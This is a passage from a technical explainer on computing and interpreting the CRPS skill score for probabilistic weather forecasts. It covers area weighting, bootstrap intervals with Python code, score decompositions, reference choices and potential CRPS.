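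Dang and Mamalakis (2026) use the other definition to evaluate *SimCast-S2S*, a machine-learning system that forecasts rainfall about three to four weeks ahead. For each test sample, they average the CRPS over all grid points, divide by the climatology's average CRPS for that sample, and then average the resulting skill scores. Each denominator averages over 55,296 grid points, so it varies much less than the reference score at a single station, and the two definitions should differ far less than in the three-day example. A fortnight of unusual rainfall over much of the globe still counts for less, because it raises the climatology's score. The paper also maps the CRPSS, which the printed formula cannot produce because it averages over the grid. The maps presumably average over time at each grid point instead.

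Since both definitions go by the name CRPSS, a paper should print its formula and say what each average runs over.

### Weighting grid points by area

On a regular grid of latitudes and longitudes, the points crowd together towards the poles. The band from 30°S to 30°N holds one third of the points but half of the Earth's surface. The areas poleward of 60° also hold a third of the points but only 13% of the surface. An average that represents area weights each point by the cosine of its latitude:

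Mean CRPS = Σ_j cos(latitude_j) × CRPS_j / Σ_j cos(latitude_j)

The forecast and reference scores both need this weighting before one is divided by the other. Fahad and Singh (2026) apply it to all their spatial averages in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*.

The weights matter when skill varies with latitude. Suppose a forecast has a skill of 0.15 between 30°S and 30°N and none elsewhere, and the reference scores are the same everywhere. The global CRPSS is then 0.075 with area weights and 0.05 without them. Dang and Mamalakis found the highest skill in the tropics, and their printed formulas give all grid points equal weight. If they used those formulas for their global figures, the figures understate the skill over the Earth's surface.

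### Pooled scores or averaged station skill

Scores from several stations can be combined in the same two ways as scores from several days. One can pool the scores of all stations and calculate a single CRPSS, or calculate a CRPSS at each station from its mean scores over time and average the results. Both methods use each station's own climatology, so this choice is separate from the problem of a pooled climatology inflating skill.

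Suppose that at nine of ten wind gust stations the reference scores 1.0 metre per second and the forecast has a skill of 0.10. At the tenth, on a mountain, the reference scores 3.0 and the skill is 0.60. The average station skill is 0.15. Summed over all stations, the forecast scores 9.3 and the reference 12.0, so the pooled CRPSS is 0.225. It is higher than the average because the mountain station has three times the weight of any other. The pooled figure measures the fraction of the network's total reference CRPS that the forecast removes, and the average describes the gain at a typical station.

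Real stations differ about as much. Lerch, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*, statistically corrected the German Weather Service's 20-member wind gust forecasts and tested the results on data from 2021 to 2023. Over 169 stations, the mean CRPS was 1.120 metres per second for the raw ensemble and 0.878 for the best correction, a pooled skill of 0.22 against the raw ensemble. At individual stations the gain reached about 60%, mostly where the raw ensemble was worst, for instance at high altitude. The paper gives the pooled means in a table and the station skill scores on a map. Lerch and colleagues left out a 170th station because a few extreme outliers there affected some of the methods.

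Averaging station skill also has a weakness, because a skill score cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If 19 stations have a skill of 0.20 and one desert station has a skill of −4, because climatology scores 0.01 mm there and the forecast 0.05 mm, the average over all 20 is −0.01, even though the desert forecast's error is small in absolute terms. When some reference scores are close to zero, pooling or the median station skill is safer.

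CRPS values for different variables cannot be pooled because they have different units. The usual headline figure for temperature and rainfall together is an average of their separate skill scores, with the weights stated.

### Bias in small samples

Even when the scores are averaged before taking their ratio, the ratio is biased in small samples. Wheatcroft shows this with squared errors. Two forecasting systems each issue single values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the outcome, so they are equally good and the true skill is 0. The ratio of their mean squared errors over N cases follows an F distribution with mean N/(N − 2). The expected skill score is therefore 1 − N/(N − 2), or −0.25 for 10 cases.

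The bias arises because the skill score divides by the reference's score, so the skill falls further when the reference happens to score well than it rises when the reference happens to score badly. Wheatcroft also simulated the skill-score forms of the Brier score and the logarithmic score with two equally useful forecasters and found both biased, while the difference between the forecasters' scores showed no bias.

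The effect is smaller for the CRPS because its values vary less from case to case. For two equally good forecasts, a standard approximation puts the bias at −v²(1 − r)/n, where v is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and r is the correlation between the two forecasts' scores. For squared errors of a normal forecast v² is 2, and for the CRPS of a calibrated normal forecast it is 0.51:

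| Number of cases | Mean squared error, unrelated scores (exact) | CRPS, unrelated scores | CRPS, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.250 | −0.051 | −0.026 |
| 30 | −0.071 | −0.017 | −0.009 |
| 100 | −0.020 | −0.005 | −0.003 |

The forecast and the reference usually score poorly on the same days, so their scores are normally positively correlated. But the figures assume independent cases, and consecutive days are not independent.

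Sampling error in the CRPSS is much larger than its bias. With 30 independent cases and a correlation of 0.5, the CRPSS of a forecast no better than its reference has a standard deviation of about 0.13, roughly fifteen times the bias. Readers can conclude very little from a published skill of 0.10 on such a sample without an uncertainty interval.

### A paired block bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates that interval by resampling the calculated scores. Because weather persists from day to day, scores on nearby dates are correlated, so the method draws blocks of consecutive dates instead of single dates.

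1. For each start date, average the forecast's CRPS over all stations or grid points, with area weights if needed. Do the same for the reference. The result is two series of n scores.
2. Choose a block length L.
3. Draw blocks of L consecutive dates at random, with replacement, and join them until there are n dates.
4. Take the forecast's and the reference's scores from those same dates, average each, and calculate the CRPSS from the two means.
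5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

In Python:

```python
def crpss_interval(f, r, L, B=1000, seed=0):
    f = np.asarray(f, dtype=float)
    r = np.asarray(r, dtype=float)
    n = len(f)
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    skill = np.empty(B)
    for b in range(B):
        starts = rng.integers(0, n - L + 1, size=-(-n // L))
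        idx = (starts[:, None] + np.arange(L)).ravel()[:n]
        skill[b] = 1 - f[idx].mean() / r[idx].mean()
    return 1 - f.mean() / r.mean(), np.quantile(skill, [0.025, 0.975])
```

Step 1 keeps all the stations of one date together because neighbouring stations share the same weather. A bootstrap that drew station-days separately would treat one storm as dozens of independent tests. The pairing in step 4 preserves the correlation between the two series. If the forecast and reference dates were drawn separately, an easy sample for one could be compared with a difficult sample for the other, and the interval would usually be too wide.

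Fahad and Singh follow this recipe with blocks of four weekly start dates and 1,000 repetitions. Their forecasts run for four weeks, so each overlaps the next three, and a block of four keeps the overlapping forecasts together. Baran and Lakatos instead let the block length vary at random, with a mean proportional to the cube root of the series length (6.4 for their 262 days). They draw 2,000 samples and use their standard deviation to build a normal interval around the estimate.

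Ignoring the dependence makes the interval much too narrow. If the correlation between scores is 0.6 from one day to the next, 0.36 over two days and so on, the variance of the mean is (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 times the value for independent days, and the interval should be twice as wide. Pohle and colleagues found about the same factor when comparing two models that forecast US economic growth, inflation and interest rates. They note that the block method still underestimates the variance when the dependence is strong and the sample is short.

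The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of dates. Fahad and Singh trained their model five times from different random seeds, and the 95% intervals across those versions ranged from ±1.3 to ±4.7 percentage points of skill, considerably wider than the intervals from resampling dates. A claim about a training method, rather than one trained model, needs both kinds of interval.

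### Many lead times at once

Skill scores usually appear as a curve over lead times. If each point has a 95% confidence interval, the confidence that all the intervals contain their true values is generally lower than 95%. With ten independent lead times, it is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Pohle and colleagues widen the intervals so that they hold jointly for all J lead times. Their simpler method, the Bonferroni band, divides the permitted error probability equally among the lead times. At 95% confidence, an interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side for one lead time and 2.81 for ten. Their other method records the largest deviation over all lead times in each bootstrap resample, measured in standard deviations, and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the multiplier. This gives narrower bands than Bonferroni when neighbouring lead times are strongly correlated. For time series they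 still recommend Bonferroni by default, because its extra width partly offsets the underestimated variance.

In the economic example, the model whose parameters vary over time had positive skill at every horizon, starting at 15%. The gain was significant only up to three quarters ahead, based on joint 90% confidence bands.

### When to report the plain difference

Subtracting the two mean scores avoids several of these problems. The difference is unbiased at any sample size. It is proper too, because the reference's score is an amount the forecaster can't influence. The order of averaging makes no difference either: on the three days the forecast was better than climatology by 1.12 °C, better by 0.64 °C and worse by 2.76 °C, so it was 0.33 °C worse on average, which is also the difference between 1.95 and 2.28. (That this matches the mean of the daily skill scores is a coincidence.)

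Wheatcroft would drop the skill score. One objection, that a perfect score is out of reach, concerns how to interpret the result. Another is that the bias inflates the chance of finding the reference superior, so tests should resample the differences instead. This second objection does not apply to the percentile interval in step 6. A ratio of means is below 1 exactly when the forecast's mean is below the reference's, so the skill score and the difference have the same sign in every resample, and their intervals either both exclude 0 or both include it. The bias distorts the size of the skill score but does not change which forecast is judged better.

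Unlike Wheatcroft, Pohle and colleagues prefer the skill score, because a difference in scores means little by itself. This argument applies more strongly to the logarithmic score than to the CRPS, which is in the units of the forecast variable, such as degrees or millimetres. A user can interpret a temperature forecast's 0.5 °C improvement over climatology, but can't tell from that difference alone whether it is a large share of climatology's score.

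The difference is the better main result to report when the reference score is close to zero, as in the desert example, when there are only a few dozen independent cases, or when the user's costs depend on errors in physical units. Only the ratio works for comparing places or variables on different scales. Printing the two mean scores next to the CRPSS lets a reader calculate either one.

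## Reading the skill score

A CRPSS of 1 requires a forecast that always puts all its probability on the value that occurs. A CRPSS of 0 means the forecast and the reference have the same mean score, and a negative CRPSS means the reference did better. For example, a forecast whose mean score is twice the reference's has a CRPSS of −1.

A skill score of 0.2 means that the forecast's mean CRPS is 20% lower than the reference's, for example 1.6 °C against 2.0 °C. Wheatcroft interprets skill in mean absolute error the same way, so a forecast error of 3 against a reference error of 4 gives a skill of 0.25, a 25% reduction. He finds this interpretation intuitive for absolute errors and much less so for squared errors. The CRPS is closer to the absolute error, because it has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error for a single-valued forecast.

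The skill score depends on how much better or worse the forecast does than climatology, so a skill of 0.2 does not mean that the forecast beat climatology in 20% of cases. In the three-day example, the forecast beat climatology on two days but did much worse on the third, which gave it a skill of −0.17. A calibrated normal forecast with a skill of 0.20 beats climatology on roughly two days in three.

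### Uncertainty, information and distance from the truth

Let G be the distribution of the outcome given everything known when the forecast goes out, F the forecast and C climatology. The expected CRPS of any forecast splits into the spread of G and the squared gap between the forecast and G. Averaging over all occasions gives three quantities:

- U, the mean of ∫ G(1 − G) dx, is the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who uses everything known.
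- I, the mean of ∫ (C − G)² dx, is the information that climatology lacks.
- D, the mean of ∫ (F − G)² dx, is the distance of the forecast from the truth.

The forecast's expected score is U + D and climatology's is U + I, so

CRPSS = 1 − (U + D)/(U + I) = (I − D)/(U + I)

which is the formula Liu and colleagues use for traffic scenes. The denominator does not change when forecasters learn more. New observations only move some of the total from U to I.

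Suppose the temperature at some place varies around its seasonal norm with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A predictable part contributes 3 °C and an unpredictable part 4 °C (3² + 4² = 5²), both normal. The correct forecast each day then has the predictable part as its mean and a standard deviation of 4 °C. The formula of Leung and colleagues gives the scores of various wrong forecasts, in °C:

| Forecast | U | D | Score | Skill |
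|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.26 | 0 | 2.26 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation 2 °C instead of 4 °C | 2.26 | 0.18 | 2.44 | 0.14 |
| Mean 2 °C too high | 2.26 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.10 |
| Both of these errors | 2.26 | 0.53 | 2.79 | 0.01 |
| Climatology | 2.26 | 0.56 | 2.82 | 0 |
| Mean 3 °C too high | 2.26 | 0.62 | 2.88 | −0.02 |
| Correct mean as a single value | 2.26 | 0.93 | 3.19 | −0.13 |

The forecast that is 3 °C too warm has negative skill, yet it ranks warm and cold days as well as the correct one. Subtracting 3 °C would restore its skill to 0.20. Negative skill therefore shows that D exceeds I, but not whether I is zero. Before discarding a forecast with negative skill, a user should check whether a simple correction would make its skill positive.

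Positive skill doesn't show that a forecast is calibrated either, only that D is smaller than I. Most of the video models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark beat climatology, but none was calibrated. With 16 samples per scene from a calibrated model, the real outcome should fall outside their range in 11.8% of cases, but it did so in 28% to 61%. LTX-2.5 had a skill of 0.30 even though the outcome fell outside its range in 50% of cases, while Cosmos3-Edge had a skill of only 0.06 with a lower rate of 44%.

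### Estimating the parts

"Miscalibration" is an imprecise name for D. Climatology is calibrated, but its D in the table is 0.56 because it ignores available information. Isolating miscalibration requires redefining G as the distribution of the outcome over all occasions when the forecaster issued the same forecast. D then measures only calibration, and I measures the information in the forecast itself.

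Arnold and colleagues use this version and write the mean score as

CRPS = MCB − DSC + UNC

where MCB is miscalibration (D), DSC is discrimination (I) and UNC is the score of climatology (U + I). The skill is (DSC − MCB)/UNC. Every method in their comparison takes UNC from the in-sample climatology, and all of them must add up to the same score. They disagree about how to estimate what a perfectly recalibrated forecast would have scored, which nobody observes.

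Candille and Talagrand (2005) group the occasions with identical forecasts and use the distribution of outcomes in each group as the recalibrated forecast. This is ideal in theory, but if no two forecasts are the same, each group holds a single outcome, so the recalibrated forecast is perfect and the method attributes the entire score to miscalibration.

Hersbach's 2000 method for ensembles looks at each gap between neighbouring members. It compares the share of members below the gap with how often the observation fell below it, and weights the squared difference by the gap's average width. Discrimination is calculated as the remainder. Arnold and colleagues give an example where that remainder is wrong. Half the time the forecast is "1 or 2, equally likely" and the outcome is 3. Otherwise the forecast is "0 or 3, equally likely" and the outcome is 0. Anyone who knows the forecast knows the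 outcome, so discrimination should be as high as possible. The mean score is 1 and climatology scores 0.75, but a slightly modified version of Hersbach's method gives a miscalibration of 0.125 and a discrimination of −0.125.

Siegert proposes explicitly choosing a recalibration method and a reference, then taking differences between mean scores. Miscalibration is the forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's, and discrimination is the reference's score minus the recalibrated forecast's. For the European summer temperatures in the earlier section, recalibration lowered the ensemble's score only from 0.138 to 0.136 K. Recalibration could therefore raise the skill against climatology only from 0.36 to about 0.37, and nearly all further improvement would have to come from a more informative forecast. Hersbach's method gave similar numbers there, which surprised Siegert because the two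 methods rest on different ideas. A drawback of Siegert's approach is that the components depend on the recalibration method chosen.

Arnold and colleagues make that choice with isotonic distributional regression, the method behind EasyUQ. Here it starts from whole distributions instead of single values, so if one forecast is higher than another at every quantile level, its recalibrated version may not be lower. Both parts are then never negative. The method works poorly when few forecasts can be ordered, as with normal forecasts of different widths, whose CDFs always cross somewhere. To reduce this problem, Arnold and colleagues cut off the far tails, where many of the crossings occur.

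Their data include one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble. The mean score is 0.75 mm and climatology's is 1.21 mm, a skill of 0.38. The last column divides the discrimination by 1.21, which gives the skill the forecast would have with its miscalibration removed:

| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) | Skill after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
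| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Brier score at each threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Pinball loss at each level | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.00 |

All five give 0.38, but they agree on little else. The 0.66 is probably too high an estimate of what post-processing could achieve, because the regression is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. A paper that reports a "reliability" or "resolution" for the CRPS should name the method, because these values are comparable only within one method.

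The mean CRPS of two combined samples is the weighted average of their mean scores, but Leutbecher notes that the components from Hersbach's method do not combine this way. They have to be recomputed from the pooled quantities.

### A scale based on correlation

For a calibrated forecast, D is 0 and the skill depends only on how much narrower the forecast is than climatology. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) shows that the expected CRPS of an ideal forecast is proportional to its standard deviation for any family of distributions that differ only in centre and width. When both climatology and the forecasts are normal, the skill is therefore 1 minus the forecast's standard deviation divided by climatology's. If the forecast's standard deviation varies from day to day, the formula uses its average.

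If the forecast mean has correlation r with the outcome, it explains a share r² of the variance and leaves a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) times climatology's. This gives

CRPSS = 1 − √(1 − r²)

If the forecaster issues only the mean, the mean's expected absolute error is √2 times the CRPS of the full distribution, so the skill becomes 1 − √2 × √(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Share of variance explained | Skill of the full distribution | Skill of the mean alone |
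|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Skill rises slowly at first as correlation increases. A correlation of 0.5, which many people would call moderate, reduces the CRPS by only 13% relative to climatology, and halving climatology's score takes a correlation of 0.87. A published CRPSS of 0.1 or 0.2 can therefore come from a quite informative forecast.

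The last column shows that a point forecast beats climatology only if r exceeds about 0.71, that is, if it explains more than half the variance. This threshold assumes that the forecast stays closer to the norm than the outcomes do. A single run of a weather model usually varies about as much as the real weather, which raises its expected absolute error to 2√(1 − r) times climatology's CRPS. Such a run needs a correlation above 0.75 to beat climatology. A deterministic model may therefore have a negative CRPSS only because it gives no estimate of uncertainty.

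### Can a forecast ever reach 1?

Wheatcroft objects that a skill score measures progress towards a perfect score that no forecast can reach. Observations of the atmosphere's present state contain errors that grow over time, so even a perfect model could issue only a probability distribution. A reader who sees 0.20 may conclude that 80% of the possible improvement remains, when the forecast may already be as good as the observations allow. Wheatcroft would prefer to divide the forecast's improvement over climatology by that of a perfect probabilistic forecast, but notes that the perfect forecast's score is never known.

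In the notation above, his preferred measure is (I − D)/I. In the 5 °C example, the correct forecast gets 1 on this measure instead of a CRPSS of 0.20, and the forecast that is 2 °C too warm gets 0.50 instead of 0.10. The CRPSS cannot exceed I/(U + I), which is 0.20 in that example.

The objection is right about the interpretation it addresses, but it matters less when skill scores are used for comparison. When two systems forecast the same cases against the same reference, U + I is the same for both, so the difference between their skill scores is the difference between their mean scores divided by U + I. Wheatcroft's version multiplies both skill scores by the same constant, (U + I)/I, so their ranking doesn't change. The unreachable maximum of 1 also has the advantage of being fixed. The reachable maximum depends on how much uncertainty counts as unavoidable, which depends on which observations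 are treated as given and would change with a better observing network.

So 0.20 is safe to read as "20% below climatology" and unsafe to read as "a fifth of the way".

### Different places, seasons and variables

Two places can have equally accurate forecasts but very different skill. Suppose calibrated forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 °C both on a tropical island and in a continental interior in winter, while climatology has a standard deviation of 2.5 °C on the island and 8 °C inland. The forecasts' mean CRPS is 1.13 °C in both places, but their skill is 0.20 on the island and 0.75 inland. The forecasts are equally useful to a farmer who needs the temperature to within two degrees, and the skill score mainly reflects how variable the climate is.

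Gneiting and colleagues mapped the skill of GraphCast, an AI weather model, against a seasonally varying climatology. Skill was generally lower in the tropics than in the middle latitudes at short lead times, but this pattern appeared to reverse at longer ones. Skill for sea-level pressure could last beyond the ten-day limit for temperature and wind near the ground, particularly in the tropics.

The information available can also change from year to year. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's seasonal forecasts had only modest skill that year, and they attribute this to a lack of strong forcing from sea-surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific, which is a fall in I. A drop in skill from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that a system got worse, unless an unchanged system forecast the same years for comparison.

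Skill scores built on different measures are not comparable, as Wheatcroft points out, although all have a maximum of 1. In the correlation table, the share of variance explained is also the skill score for the squared error of the forecast mean. A forecast with r = 0.8 has a skill of 0.64 on that measure and 0.40 on the CRPS.

Verifying only the cases in which something extreme happened is always misleading. Leutbecher's slides include an example from Sebastian Lerch in which the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Alice forecasts exactly that distribution, and Bob forecasts a normal distribution centred on 4. Over 10,000 cases, Alice's mean CRPS is 0.56 and Bob's is 3.53. But for an outcome of 3.3, typical of the ten largest, Alice scores 2.74 and Bob 0.42, so verifying only the extremes would rank Bob above Alice. The proper alternative is to keep all the cases and give more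 weight to high thresholds inside the integral. Selecting cases by season, or by anything else known in advance, does not cause this problem.

### What published values refer to

The meaning of a skill score depends heavily on the reference. In recent ECMWF figures, the headline curve for the ensemble, published in Haiden and Chevallier's article, uses a forecast from the fixed ERA5 system as its reference instead of climatology. A normal spread is added around that forecast to make it a distribution. A skill of 0 on the curve means matching an older forecasting system, which is much harder to beat than climatology at five days ahead. Difficult weather worsens both forecasts, so the curve follows changes in the forecasting system more closely than it would with climatology as the reference.

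Developers often use the previous version as the reference. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the November 2024 upgrade of the physics-based model lowered the CRPS of temperature 2 metres above the ground by 11% at day 1 and 2% at day 10 in the northern winter. For wind speed at 10 metres, the reductions were 12% and 6%. Each reduction is a skill score against the old version, so 11% is a score of 0.11. ECMWF's AI ensemble, in operation since July 2025, has an even lower CRPS, and Haiden (2026) reports that its 2-metre temperature errors are up to 15% lower than those of the physics-based ensemble.

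Skill against one reference converts to skill against another by multiplying the remaining fractions:

1 − new skill = (1 − old skill) × (1 − improvement)

If the old version had a skill of 0.50 against climatology, an 11% improvement in CRPS raises it to 1 − 0.50 × 0.89 = 0.555. At a long lead time, where the old skill was perhaps 0.05, a 2% improvement raises it to 0.069. This calculation is exact when all the scores cover the same cases.

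Skill scores against climatology in Liu and colleagues' benchmark range from −0.30 to 0.56. For a calibrated normal forecast, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.9. Their best model is overconfident, so its samples probably contain more information than that correlation implies.

### Potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues proposed another skill measure, PCS, in 2025 for models that issue a single value. They turn each model's values into distributions by fitting EasyUQ to the evaluation data. The mean CRPS of these distributions is called the potential CRPS, or PC. PCS is 1 minus the ratio of PC to the score of the in-sample climatology. It always lies between 0 and 1, because climatology is among the distributions that EasyUQ may choose.

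PC and PCS depend only on the order of the model's values. The paper's simulation compared four forecasts built from the same information: a number describing the state of the weather, and the mean, median and 90% quantile of the outcome given that state. Their root-mean-square errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, and which one scored best depended on the error measure. All four had a PC of 3.52 and a PCS of 0.324. In the temperature example, the single value with a skill of −0.13 would have a PCS of about 0.20 in a large sample, and adding 3 °C to it would not change that.

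On WeatherBench 2 data for 2020, the AI model Pangu-Weather had a PCS of 0.843 for 2-metre temperature one day ahead when ECMWF's operational analysis was used both to start the forecasts and to evaluate them, and 0.865 when ERA5 was used for both. This was the largest gap among 30 such pairs, and no other exceeded 0.018. The scores are high partly because the reference climatology pools the whole year. In the town with the sine-curve climate, knowing the date alone gave a skill score of about 0.6. In that town, a score of 0.843 would convert to about 0.61 against the climatology for the date.

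Gneiting and colleagues also compared the PC of ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast with the mean CRPS of its operational ensemble, grid point by grid point, and found close agreement. PC was somewhat too optimistic at one day and too pessimistic at seven and ten days, when an ensemble provides more information about forecast uncertainty than a single run can.

The measure is narrower in scope than the CRPSS because it removes most of D before scoring. It therefore suits comparisons between models whose output will be post-processed anyway, but it is no guide for someone who uses the raw output. A useless forecast will usually score slightly above 0, since the distributions are fitted to the same outcomes that are used to score them. The paper recommends the measure for samples of a few hundred to a few thousand cases, and the ordinary CRPS for forecasts that are already distributions.
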